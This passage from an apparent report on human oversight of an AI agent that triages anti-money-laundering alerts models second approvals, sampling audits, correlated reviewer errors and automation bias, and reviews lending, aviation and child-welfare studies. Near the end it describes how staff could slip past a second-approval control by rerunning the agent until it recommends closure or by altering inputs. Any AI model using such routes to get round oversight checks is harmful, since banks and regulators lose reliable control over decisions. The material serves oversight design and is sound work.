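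Both rules put two names on the record, and a bank could describe either as the four-eyes principle, but one makes closing harder and the other escalating. Requiring a second signature favors whichever outcome takes effect without it. The wording of a rule reveals little about this effect. Sah and Stiglitz show that a system in which one acceptance is enough works exactly like one in which a project goes ahead unless both reviewers veto it.

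A bank can find out which outcome its rule protects by checking what happens if the second person never answers. If the software closes an alert after ten days without a reply from the officer, closing is the protected outcome, regardless of the written policy.

Managers may still prefer the reversed rule. If the officer also turned down 30 per cent of the needless objections, managers would see these fall from 447 to 313 but would not see the 7.2 additional wrong closures.

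### What a 5 per cent sample finds

A bank that can't afford a second approval for every closure may have a tester reopen some of them. A random 5 per cent of the 9,000 closures is 450 files, which contain about three wrong closures. A tester who catches 40 per cent of wrong closures will find an average of 1.2 a month.

A clean test result is weak evidence about that month's closures. Each wrong closure has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a finding, because it must be in the sample (5 per cent) and the tester must notice it (40 per cent). The chance of finding none of the 60 wrong closures is therefore 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent. If analysts had already caught 24 of them, the tester would find nothing in almost half of all months.

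The sample would also give little warning of a sudden fault. If a bad update doubled the agent's wrong closures to 120 a month, the tester would still find one or none in about three months out of ten. Over six months the tester would find 14 on average instead of seven, which is enough to worry a manager, but by then the bank would have wrongly closed an extra 360 alerts.

The sample also understates the error rate, because the tester misses some wrong closures just as an analyst would. If the tester finds 1.2 wrong closures on average in 450 files, simple scaling gives 24 in 9,000, when the true number is 60. The bank can correct for this only if it knows the tester's detection rate. It can measure that rate by adding test cases with known answers to the tester's queue unannounced. If the tester catches 40 per cent of them, the bank divides 24 by 0.4 and gets 60.

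Those 1.2 findings would also be mixed in with about 22 needless objections, so someone has to investigate all of them before the bank can count the real errors. Sampling corrects about one case a month, compared with 14 for a second approval of every closure. Its purpose is to measure errors, and it takes about a twentieth as much reading as the second approvals.

### When the two reviewers make the same mistakes

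Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers' judgments are independent. Few second approvals at a bank meet that condition, because the second reviewer usually sees the AI agent's recommendation, the same summary the analyst read, and the analyst's approval.

If the second reviewer always repeats the first reviewer's judgment, 36 wrong closures remain, the same as with one reviewer, and the bank has spent 711 hours on second approvals without reducing errors. If the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's judgment half the time and judges independently the other half, 28.8 remain, which is half the reduction a fully independent second reviewer would achieve. The records look the same in all these cases.

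Part of the cause is anchoring, in which a figure or verdict seen early pulls later judgments towards it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that anchors make people notice mainly the information that fits them. If the bank asks second reviewers for their own view first, it has to hide both the agent's recommendation and the analyst's decision until they have given it.

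Hiding the earlier answers doesn't make the reviewers independent if the same cases are hard for both. Suppose 30 of the 60 wrong closures are easy and each reviewer catches 70 per cent of them, while the other 30 are hard and each reviewer catches 10 per cent. Each reviewer still catches 40 per cent overall. But two reviewers working separately would miss 27 wrong closures, 24 of them hard, instead of the 21.6 expected if their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would mostly catch the easy cases again.

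A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would struggle to spot that the restaurant's terrace is closed, because the summary presents the terrace as the explanation for the cash. A second reviewer who starts from the account history, or who can check whether the premises are trading, might notice. The bank gains more by giving the second reviewer different evidence than by choosing someone more senior to read the same summary.

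Some shared mistakes are easier to find across many cases than in a single case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where a person studies how the system behaves over many tasks and changes it. Each analyst may see "terrace" in only one closed file, but a systemic reviewer who sees it in 80 has reason to ask whether all 80 terraces are open.

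### Why approvers stop looking

The arithmetic so far also assumes that reviewers work as hard in pairs as they do alone. In part of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz instead let reviewers choose how strict to be. When a project needs two acceptances, each reviewer is less strict than they would be alone, because the first knows that someone will recheck the decision and the second knows that someone has already checked it. This is sensible in their model, since two very strict reviewers would reject too many good projects.

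At the invented bank, the same relaxation could cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer. If each reviewer's detection rate fell from 40 per cent to about 23 per cent, the two together would catch no more wrong closures than one careful reviewer. They would probably also raise fewer needless objections, so the team would seem to have improved.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a superior may approve almost everything. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always reject it, but both have to work to find out which projects are good. If the superior has done that work, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves the proposal because an alternative chosen blindly could be worse, so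 the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

Let *E* be the chance that the superior becomes informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. *B* is the value to her of her best choice, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's choice. Before the cost of her effort, she expects to gain

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

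Raising *E* is therefore worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her. She gains less by checking when the subordinate is more diligent or their interests match more closely.

An officer has very little to gain from checking the average file when the AI agent always has an answer and its recommended closures are right 99.3 per cent of the time, as the invented bank's are. Sterz and colleagues likewise call it rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. Even an officer who is neither lazy nor biased might therefore approve everything, although the bank employs the officer to find the 0.7 per cent of recommended closures that are wrong.

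Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both lead a superior to check a subordinate's work less. One officer countersigning all 8,529 closures in 21 working days would handle about 400 a day, with little more than a minute for each. When a decision loses value with delay, the superior in their model spends less time investigating, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. An approaching SAR deadline or a customer waiting for a payment could have that effect on an officer.

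Adding approvers can leave more errors uncaught. Aghion and Tirole consider several superiors who share the benefit of a good decision equally. Each has less reason to check, since the others may do it. Suppose a single officer would check closely enough to catch 40 per cent of wrong closures. If two officers share the credit, and the burden of checking rises with the square of effort, Aghion and Tirole's equations imply that each officer would catch only 17 per cent, and together they would catch 31 per cent. The bank would have about 42 wrong closures left with two officers, compared with 36 with one.

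That result depends on how much harder the work gets as an officer checks more files. If each officer could easily check 40 per cent of files properly but couldn't check any more, sharing the credit wouldn't reduce anybody's effort, and two officers would together catch 64 per cent, as in the simple table. A bank is probably somewhere between these two cases, and it can move towards the better one by measuring each approver's detection rate separately so that neither can rely on the other.

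In the model, subordinates also put less effort into finding good proposals when their superior often overrules them. If three in ten of the analysts' objections had no effect and their detection rate fell from 40 to 30 per cent as a result, the reversed rule would produce 12.6 corrections instead of 16.8.

Aghion and Tirole limit this argument to work in which nobody knows the right choice in advance. They accept that closer monitoring improves behaviour where both sides already know what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement. A bank can therefore check whether analysts open the files they approve without discouraging them from looking for objections, but it will discourage them if it makes every objection wait for an officer who hasn't read the file.

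### What an overseer needs besides a signature

Aghion and Tirole concentrate on information and incentives, while Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that they consider each necessary and together sufficient for effective oversight. They draw on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, and treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight.

| Condition | What it means | How a bank can undermine it |
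|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | Officers routinely drop analysts' objections |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the case and the possible remedies | The screen shows only the AI agent's summary |
| Self-control | The person can stay attentive and act on a decision | One officer reads 400 similar files a day |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Bonuses depend on closures per hour |

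Because every condition is necessary, strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. The officer who countersigns 400 closures a day can stop any of them but knows hardly anything about them. Under the reversed rule, the analyst has read the file but can't act on it. An escalation button that leads to an officer's unread queue is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to influence the system.

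They also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. On their account, an officer without enough time or information to judge a closure is therefore not morally responsible for missing the mistake, even though the officer's name is on the closure. They acknowledge that regulators and courts may take a different view of legal responsibility.

Accountability can make people more attentive, but they warn that an overseer who has to file a report after overriding the system may decide not to override it. This warning applies to any bank that asks analysts for written reasons. If approving takes one click and objecting takes a paragraph, analysts may approve to avoid the extra work. Asking for one sentence in either case would avoid this.

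The four conditions don't specify how much of each a bank needs. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A bank could therefore conclude that it meets all four conditions and still have reviewers who miss most wrong closures. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing why a measured detection rate is low.

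Many of the causes are within the bank's control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that because the EU's AI Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems, it does too little to address design and context as causes of automation bias. Warning analysts about the bias won't help much if their queue allows them only a minute per file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, suggests that designers may be unable to stop somebody with a conflict of interest, but can make the job more satisfying, which should make people more likely to want to do it well.

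### Overseers who are themselves overseen

Laux expects some overseers to lack competence or have bad incentives, and asks how an institution can limit the damage. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. Analysts and countersigning officers are first-degree overseers, and the independent tester is a second-degree one. His own example is Meta, where human moderators decide whether some posts stay up and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals.

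The distinction between analysts and testers matters because they need different skills and face different pressures. An analyst has to understand restaurants and cash, while a tester also needs enough statistics to know what an empty sample means. Analysts are short of time. An outside tester may want the bank to rehire them next year, which is one reason Laux proposes rotating auditors, though he concedes that a new auditor takes time to learn the system.

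Laux also supports decisions by more than one person, partly because some people are corruptible. A second approval works much better against bribery than against honest error. If one analyst in a hundred takes bribes and the software picks the second approver at random, the chance that both are corrupt is about one in 10,000. But two honest analysts may well make the same mistake, such as overlooking a closed terrace.

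This protection disappears if analysts choose their own second approver. A corrupt analyst will choose an accomplice or a colleague who approves cases without opening the file. Choosing the approver at random adds no work and also stops honest analysts from gradually coming to favour whoever approves fastest.

Laux wrote his principles mainly for public institutions, where citizens can see who oversees whom. At a bank, most second-degree oversight of closures is confidential. The testers who perform it can also miss errors without anyone knowing, just like the people they check, and a third layer of overseers would have the same problem. Seeded test cases avoid it because the bank knows the right answers before the overseer opens the file.

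## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

A second approval is worth requiring only if reviewers catch enough wrong closures. Experiments can measure how many they catch, because the researcher knows the right answers and decides at random who gets which advice. But none of the experiments closest to compliance work tests authority levels directly, by randomly assigning some analysts to close alerts alone and others to get a second approval. Instead, researchers have varied what reviewers see, whether they get a machine's advice and whether they may adjust it. Most of the evidence comes from lending, hiring, retail and aviation.

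### Loan officers who disagree at the right moment

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a way to use recent random audits to decide which events a firm may approve or block automatically. On three sets of transaction data, the method automated between 67 and 84 per cent of events. Deng simulated the audits without human reviewers, so these figures don't measure how often a human auditor would miss a fraud.

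Experiments in lending use real reviewers. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. They varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information, and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, and the gain came from the few cases in which an evaluator corrected a mistake. Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but they chose better cases to disagree about. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. The improvement came mainly from approving good borrowers whom the lender would otherwise have rejected, without a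 significant rise in risky approvals. Lu's account gives no figures for these findings.

Evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm were most useful when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. In the restaurant's case, a summary might attribute the cash deposits to weekend trade and then list three from Tuesdays and Wednesdays. A careful analyst could catch that. But nothing in the summary contradicts the story about the terrace. Showing analysts the agent's reasoning should therefore help them catch careless errors more than a plausible story built on a false fact.

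Two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang, found a similar result at a large Asian microloan company. In their *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators made much better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanation. Because the studies overlap in authors and design, this is weaker support than an independent replication would be. Lenders also eventually learn who defaulted, an advantage that alert reviewers lack.

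A person's involvement can also change how other people treat the result. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't compromise the quality of the advice, but it made customers more likely to follow it, especially for riskier decisions, and in this setting they were better off for doing so. In a compliance department the same trust could do harm, because an officer might be more willing to countersign a closure with an analyst's name on it even if the analyst hadn't checked the agent's work.

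### Overseers who knew that the advice was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger tests with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

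The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks. The "hiring" task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. In the "lending" task, applicants received money, saw it triple and decided how much to give back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both. They told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Both versions of the generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

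Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one, so they didn't make the corrections that a policy of human oversight assumes. When deciding alone, they slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The overseers also often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with an AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The AI's bias still affected the overseers' choices, so a bank can't conclude that its analysts are rejecting the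 bad recommendations just because they reject many.

The pay makes the result harder to interpret because the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one, at least on the data the researchers used to build it. A professional who wanted the money therefore had a reason to accept its bias, and some jobs create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

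The test differs considerably from alert review. Participants compared two strangers on six characteristics and had no records to check, whereas an analyst who doubts an agent's summary can open the account history.

### When agreement counts as bias

Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. This rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because an analyst who agreed with all 9,000 of the invented bank's recommended closures would be right 99.3 per cent of the time. To find out whether analysts defer too much, a bank has to look at what they do when the recommendation is wrong.

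The choice of participants also affects the results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the outcome and a reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, and these included all four studies that found no bias.

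This is encouraging for banks, since analysts are experts doing their own job. However, the survey suggests that lack of incentive was a large cause of the bias. An analyst paid by closures per hour has much the same incentive as an online worker paid by the task, and expertise may not help much if the analyst has no time to use it.

### Giving people the right to override

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested an override right on 428 working trade creditors, which are suppliers that let business customers pay later. All of them used a credit model from the company Credit2B that recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave about half the creditors an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

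Many lenders had to attach the Credit2B report to each loan approval, and some needed senior management's consent to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report itself, so the paperwork still matched the lender's decision. In effect, the slider made overriding easier, which brings this experiment closer than the others to a test of authority levels.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18 per cent more than the others. They also had a 13 per cent larger reduction in late payments over the next two months. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies and those with social media accounts, Costello and colleagues detected no benefit from the lenders' judgment.

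When several lenders competed for a customer, overrides made late payment worse. The lenders with the slider won more orders overall, which suggests they accepted risk to gain sales. Someone at a bank could likewise use an override to keep a profitable customer, and any crime the bank failed to report as a result would not appear in sales figures.

The result has several weaknesses. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, points out that lenders without the slider could also depart from the model. The lenders with it also received an email and a webinar invitation encouraging them to use their private knowledge, so part of the effect may come from the encouragement. Costello and colleagues didn't register their comparisons of customer groups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Above all, they didn't vary who had to approve an override.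 They grouped together all lenders with the slider, whether those lenders had dropped a requirement for senior consent or never had one.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a software tool's recommendations. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with mature and declining ones. A new product has a short sales history, much as a private company has a thin credit file, and in both experiments people improved on the machine where it had little data.

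Those results support giving analysts the most freedom where they have information the agent lacks. They also suggest asking analysts for the fact behind an override, since a merchant with a hunch about an old product probably felt as confident as one who knew something new. Unlike a wrong closure, though, a merchant's mistake shows up in the accounts.

The right to override a machine can also make people more willing to accept it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test and paid a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. The model was chosen by 32 per cent of those who couldn't change its forecasts and about three-quarters of those who could make limited changes.

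In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. About 70 per cent chose it whether they could adjust each forecast by ten points, five or only two, compared with 47 per cent when they could make no change. Those who could make changes also forecast better, because the model was better than they were and they used it more.

Giving forecasters some control over a good model is an easy and useful fix when they distrust it. For a bank it is also a warning, because people seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have. An override button that analysts hardly ever use could make them comfortable with the agent without helping them catch its mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, since Dietvorst and colleagues let people refuse the model altogether, while an analyst has to work with whatever agent the bank has bought.

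### A second person with the same instruments

The best-known experiments on whether a second person reduces automation bias come from aviation. In the first, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simple flight simulation in which they had to watch several gauges and respond to events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced most events correctly. When the aid missed an event that the gauges plainly showed, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among students without it.

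The researchers call this an omission error, because the person does nothing when the machine gives no prompt. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it. An analyst makes a commission error by accepting a closure when the account history contradicts the agent's summary. If the analyst overlooks a payment because the agent left it out, that is an omission error, which is harder to prevent because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

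In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) then compared students working alone with students in two-person crews. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that automation bias persisted in trained crews of professional pilots, and that neither training about the bias nor prompts on the display had any effect.

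These results are relevant to second approvals because both members of a crew had the same instruments and the same aid, much as an analyst and an officer may read the same summary from an agent. The crews behaved as theory predicts for reviewers who make the same mistakes.

A second approval could work better or worse in a compliance department than in a cockpit. A crew has seconds to respond while flying the aircraft, whereas a compliance officer can in principle spend an hour on one file. Crew members work side by side, so one may assume that the other is watching the gauges. A bank can keep its two reviewers apart and hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, an arrangement the crew experiments didn't test. But the students' gauges were always right, while an analyst's records can be accurate and still lack the decisive fact, as with the terrace.

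Accountability had a more promising effect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

A bank could easily copy the interview, but the rest of the experiment would be harder to reproduce because the researchers knew which decisions were wrong. A manager who asks an analyst to justify last month's closures doesn't know which ones were wrong, and is likely to end up discussing the backlog instead. Seeding the analyst's work with test cases that have known answers would give the manager specific decisions to ask about.

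### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a small but statistically reliable 0.23 standard deviations. However, the pair did better than the person alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The pairs also did worse on making decisions than on creating things such as text. The EDPS lists the belief that combined systems work better as a doubtful assumption about oversight.

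The experiments in this analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved the kind of language model that now writes alert summaries. The later loan experiment by Wang and colleagues is a counterexample, because people improved on a highly accurate algorithm by correcting a few selected cases. One field experiment doesn't overturn an average of 106 experiments, but results varied widely around that average.

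A more basic difficulty in applying the analysis to alerts is that accuracy is a poor measure of success when one kind of error matters much more than the other. At the invented bank, one reviewer cuts the wrong closures from 60 to 36 but adds 447 needless objections, so the error rate rises from 0.7 to 5.4 per cent. If accuracy were the only measure, the bank should dismiss the reviewer, even though 24 cases that would have been wrongly closed now reach an investigator.

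A bank can't tell from an average across experiments on unrelated tasks whether that exchange is worthwhile. But the analysis is a good reason to doubt that a reviewer is helping until the bank has counted both kinds of error.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

Wrong closures are rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, much as a security officer searches luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

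The effect also appears in experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

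Alert review involves more reading than looking, so an experiment on email is perhaps a closer match. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 messages to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages, depending on the group. People were significantly more likely to fall for an attack when attacks were rarest.

At the invented bank, one recommended closure in 150 is wrong, so these errors are rarer than the rarest attacks in that experiment. About one in four of the alerts that the agent recommends escalating warrants a report. If rarity affects analysts as it affected these participants, a second approver will notice more of the mistakes among recommended escalations than among recommended closures. That strengthens the case for requiring a second approval when an analyst wants to close an alert against the agent's advice,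 and weakens it for ordinary closures.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a paradox that follows from this, in which the attacks that remain become harder for people to catch as a machine filters out more of them. Suppose a better agent halves the invented bank's wrong closures from 60 to 30, and the analysts' detection rate drops from 40 to 25 per cent because they see so few. About 22 wrong closures would then remain, compared with 36 before. The bank is still better off, but if it had planned on the analysts still catching 40 per cent, it would have expected only 18.

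Rarity also affects how a bank should test its reviewers. If half the files in a training session deserved a report and the reviewers performed like the radiologists, they would catch 88 per cent there but only 70 per cent in their daily work. A bank that used the 88 per cent to correct its testers' findings for missed cases would estimate 48 wrong closures a month when there were really 60. Seeded cases therefore belong in the ordinary queue, in small numbers. Even 50 a month among the 9,000 closures would nearly double the number of cases to find, so the reviewers might do slightly better than usual.

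*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) describes one remedy. Volunteers missed rare targets because they had become too ready to decide that nothing was there, not because they had become worse at telling targets from other objects. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice in which targets were common, with immediate feedback, kept people alert when targets became rare again. A bank could have analysts start each shift by reviewing 20 old files, half of which had led to a report, and give them the answers straight away. This would probably lead to more needless escalations, since people who are readier to see a problem will also see some that aren't there.

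### Habit, careers and real queues

Most of these experiments ended before participants could form habits. Gaudeul and colleagues asked for 12 choices. An analyst at the invented bank, by contrast, might approve several hundred closures a week and learn over a year that the agent is nearly always right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people encounter the same algorithm repeatedly, but a laboratory can't easily reproduce a year of routine work.

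Career pressures are even harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers usually pay participants for accurate decisions, and participants don't risk losing a promotion if a decision annoys an account manager. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of loan records from a company that lends to small businesses, found that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when a decision depended on soft information, such as a personal impression of the borrower. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The loans weren't assigned at random, so the study can't prove what caused the difference, but it covers pressures that most experiments leave out.

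Participants also rarely face a queue. In most laboratory tasks everyone gets the same number of cases, so a person who spends ten minutes on a suspicious one doesn't leave 40 others waiting. A bank analyst who checks one file carefully has less time for the others, and may skim the next five.

A bank could fill much of this gap by running its own experiment. It could randomly assign recommended closures to one reviewer or two, with seeded cases in both groups. If one reviewer catches 40 per cent of the seeded cases and two independent reviewers together catch 64 per cent, about 65 seeded cases in each group would give the bank an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's judgment half the time, the pair catches only 52 per cent, and the bank would need about 270 seeded cases in each group. It would need more if some analysts are much better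 than others. The trial should run for several months, so that the second reviewers have time to get used to the first ones being right.

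## What records of working systems show about overrides

The logs of a working system can cover years of decisions by people with real caseloads, managers and careers, which most experiments don't. But the cases were not assigned at random, and often nobody knows which decisions were right.

### What banks and vendors have published

Few banks seem to publish how often their analysts reject an AI agent's recommendations. Banks could easily calculate this rate, since their case systems normally store both the recommendation and the final decision. But they have little to gain from publishing it, because a high rate suggests that the agent is poor, and a low rate suggests that analysts aren't checking its recommendations. The public figures come from vendors and development teams, and none appears to have had an outside audit.

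One paper, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), reports a month of live use of a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A language model writes a narrative to go with the alerts, and three full-time analysts review them. The system produced 302 alerts a month with a yield of 89 per cent, compared with 211 alerts and 61 per cent for the older rules.

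The paper equates a higher yield with fewer false positives, so yield is presumably the share of alerts that the analysts confirmed. If so, they rejected about 33 alerts a month from the new system and 82 from the old one. The new system may be better, but persuasive narratives could also explain some of the extra agreement, since the analysts said that the narratives made triage easier. Testing this would require someone to decide a sample of the same alerts without reading the narratives. Each analyst also had only about 100 alerts a month, or five per working day, far fewer than many reviewers handle.

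The other figures are less comparable to an override rate. Sardine's figures for its agent concern account opening. Naik and colleagues had six investigators rate AI-drafted reports, but didn't publish how often investigators rejected or rewrote a draft. Their conclusion mentions a time saving of around 61 per cent, but this is the investigators' average rating of 3.06 out of 5 converted to a percentage, so it measures their opinion of the time saved.

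*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), whose author works for a bank, tested language models on invented customers and public sanctions lists. The models left far less work for Level 2 than a fixed rule applying the same policy, but they let through about 2 per cent of the listed people whom the rule had escalated. The author concludes that people need to review the models' closures but not their escalations, which agrees with the case for protecting escalation. No analyst took part, so the test can't show how many of those people a reviewer would have caught.

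### A hotline where some overrides need a supervisor

The best-documented system with tiered override rights is in child welfare rather than banking. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since 2016 its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20 using county records. The staff decide whether to send an investigator. The county calls an investigation mandatory for some of the highest scores, but a supervisor can approve an exception.

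A bank would have much the same arrangement if its analysts could escalate an alert alone but needed a second approval to close one against the agent's advice.

A software fault at the hotline caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test this arrangement, comparing what staff did with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they hadn't been ignoring it.

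This finding is more encouraging than most experiments on automation bias, probably in part because hotline staff have their own sources of information. They speak to the caller and can look up the family's history, so a low score for a family with a long record of serious reports would look odd to them.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. Staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports leading to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. The effect on accuracy was less clear and depended on how the researchers measured it. Staff disagreed with the tool in both directions and at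 all scores, so the one-third figure isn't the rate at which supervisors approved exceptions.

Staff don't decide whether to override on the merits alone. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with staff and observation of their work. It found that their reliance on the model's score depended partly on what they knew beyond the model's data, and partly on pressures and incentives within the organisation.

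A bank may not get the same results. Unlike hotline staff, an analyst has no caller to question and may see only the agent's summary. The agent also supplies an argument, which is harder to resist than a bare number. Hotline staff send an investigator in a large share of cases, so serious cases aren't rare, whereas only one in 150 of the invented bank's recommended closures is wrong. The county applied its supervisor rule to every case in the mandatory group, so the study shows that the rule didn't stop staff from correcting errors, but not how many more they would have corrected without it.

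### When staff can't change the decision but can change the inputs

Some lenders have taken the decision away from their staff. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied roughly 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. A score decided whether an applicant got the loan, and the loan officer couldn't override it. But the officer entered the applicant's details, could change them and rerun the score, and earned more for lending more.

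Officers made more attempts when the first score fell short of the cut-off, and the loans that needed extra attempts defaulted more often than others. This suggests that officers were adjusting the details to get the answer they wanted. An officer might have had an innocent reason to try again, such as finding a payslip that the applicant had forgotten, but if the extra attempts had only corrected mistakes, these loans should have performed as well as others.

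Requiring a second approval can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a working paper by Brown, Schaller and colleagues, studied small-business lending in Switzerland, where an officer proposes a credit rating and a second person may have to approve it. Officers who expected this check proposed more generous ratings, apparently because they thought the approver would lower them, and this left the approver with a less honest proposal to review.

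In both cases the bank restricted the decision, and people influenced the information behind it instead. A compliance analyst could do the same. If closing an alert against the agent's advice needs a second approval, the analyst can raise the customer's expected monthly cash, choose a less serious alert category, or leave an awkward fact out of the note to the approver. The bank would not record any of these as an override.

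An AI agent adds an easier way to avoid a second approval, because it may answer differently when asked again. Suppose an agent correctly recommends escalating a borderline alert on 70 per cent of runs and closing it on the other 30 per cent. An analyst who runs it four times has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one recommendation to close, which the analyst can then accept alone.

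The bank can prevent this by keeping the first recommendation and sending any later change to the second approver, along with whatever new fact prompted the rerun. It should also log every run and every edit to a customer's profile while an alert is open. A tester can then check whether reruns are concentrated in cases where the first answer was inconvenient, as Berg and colleagues found.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

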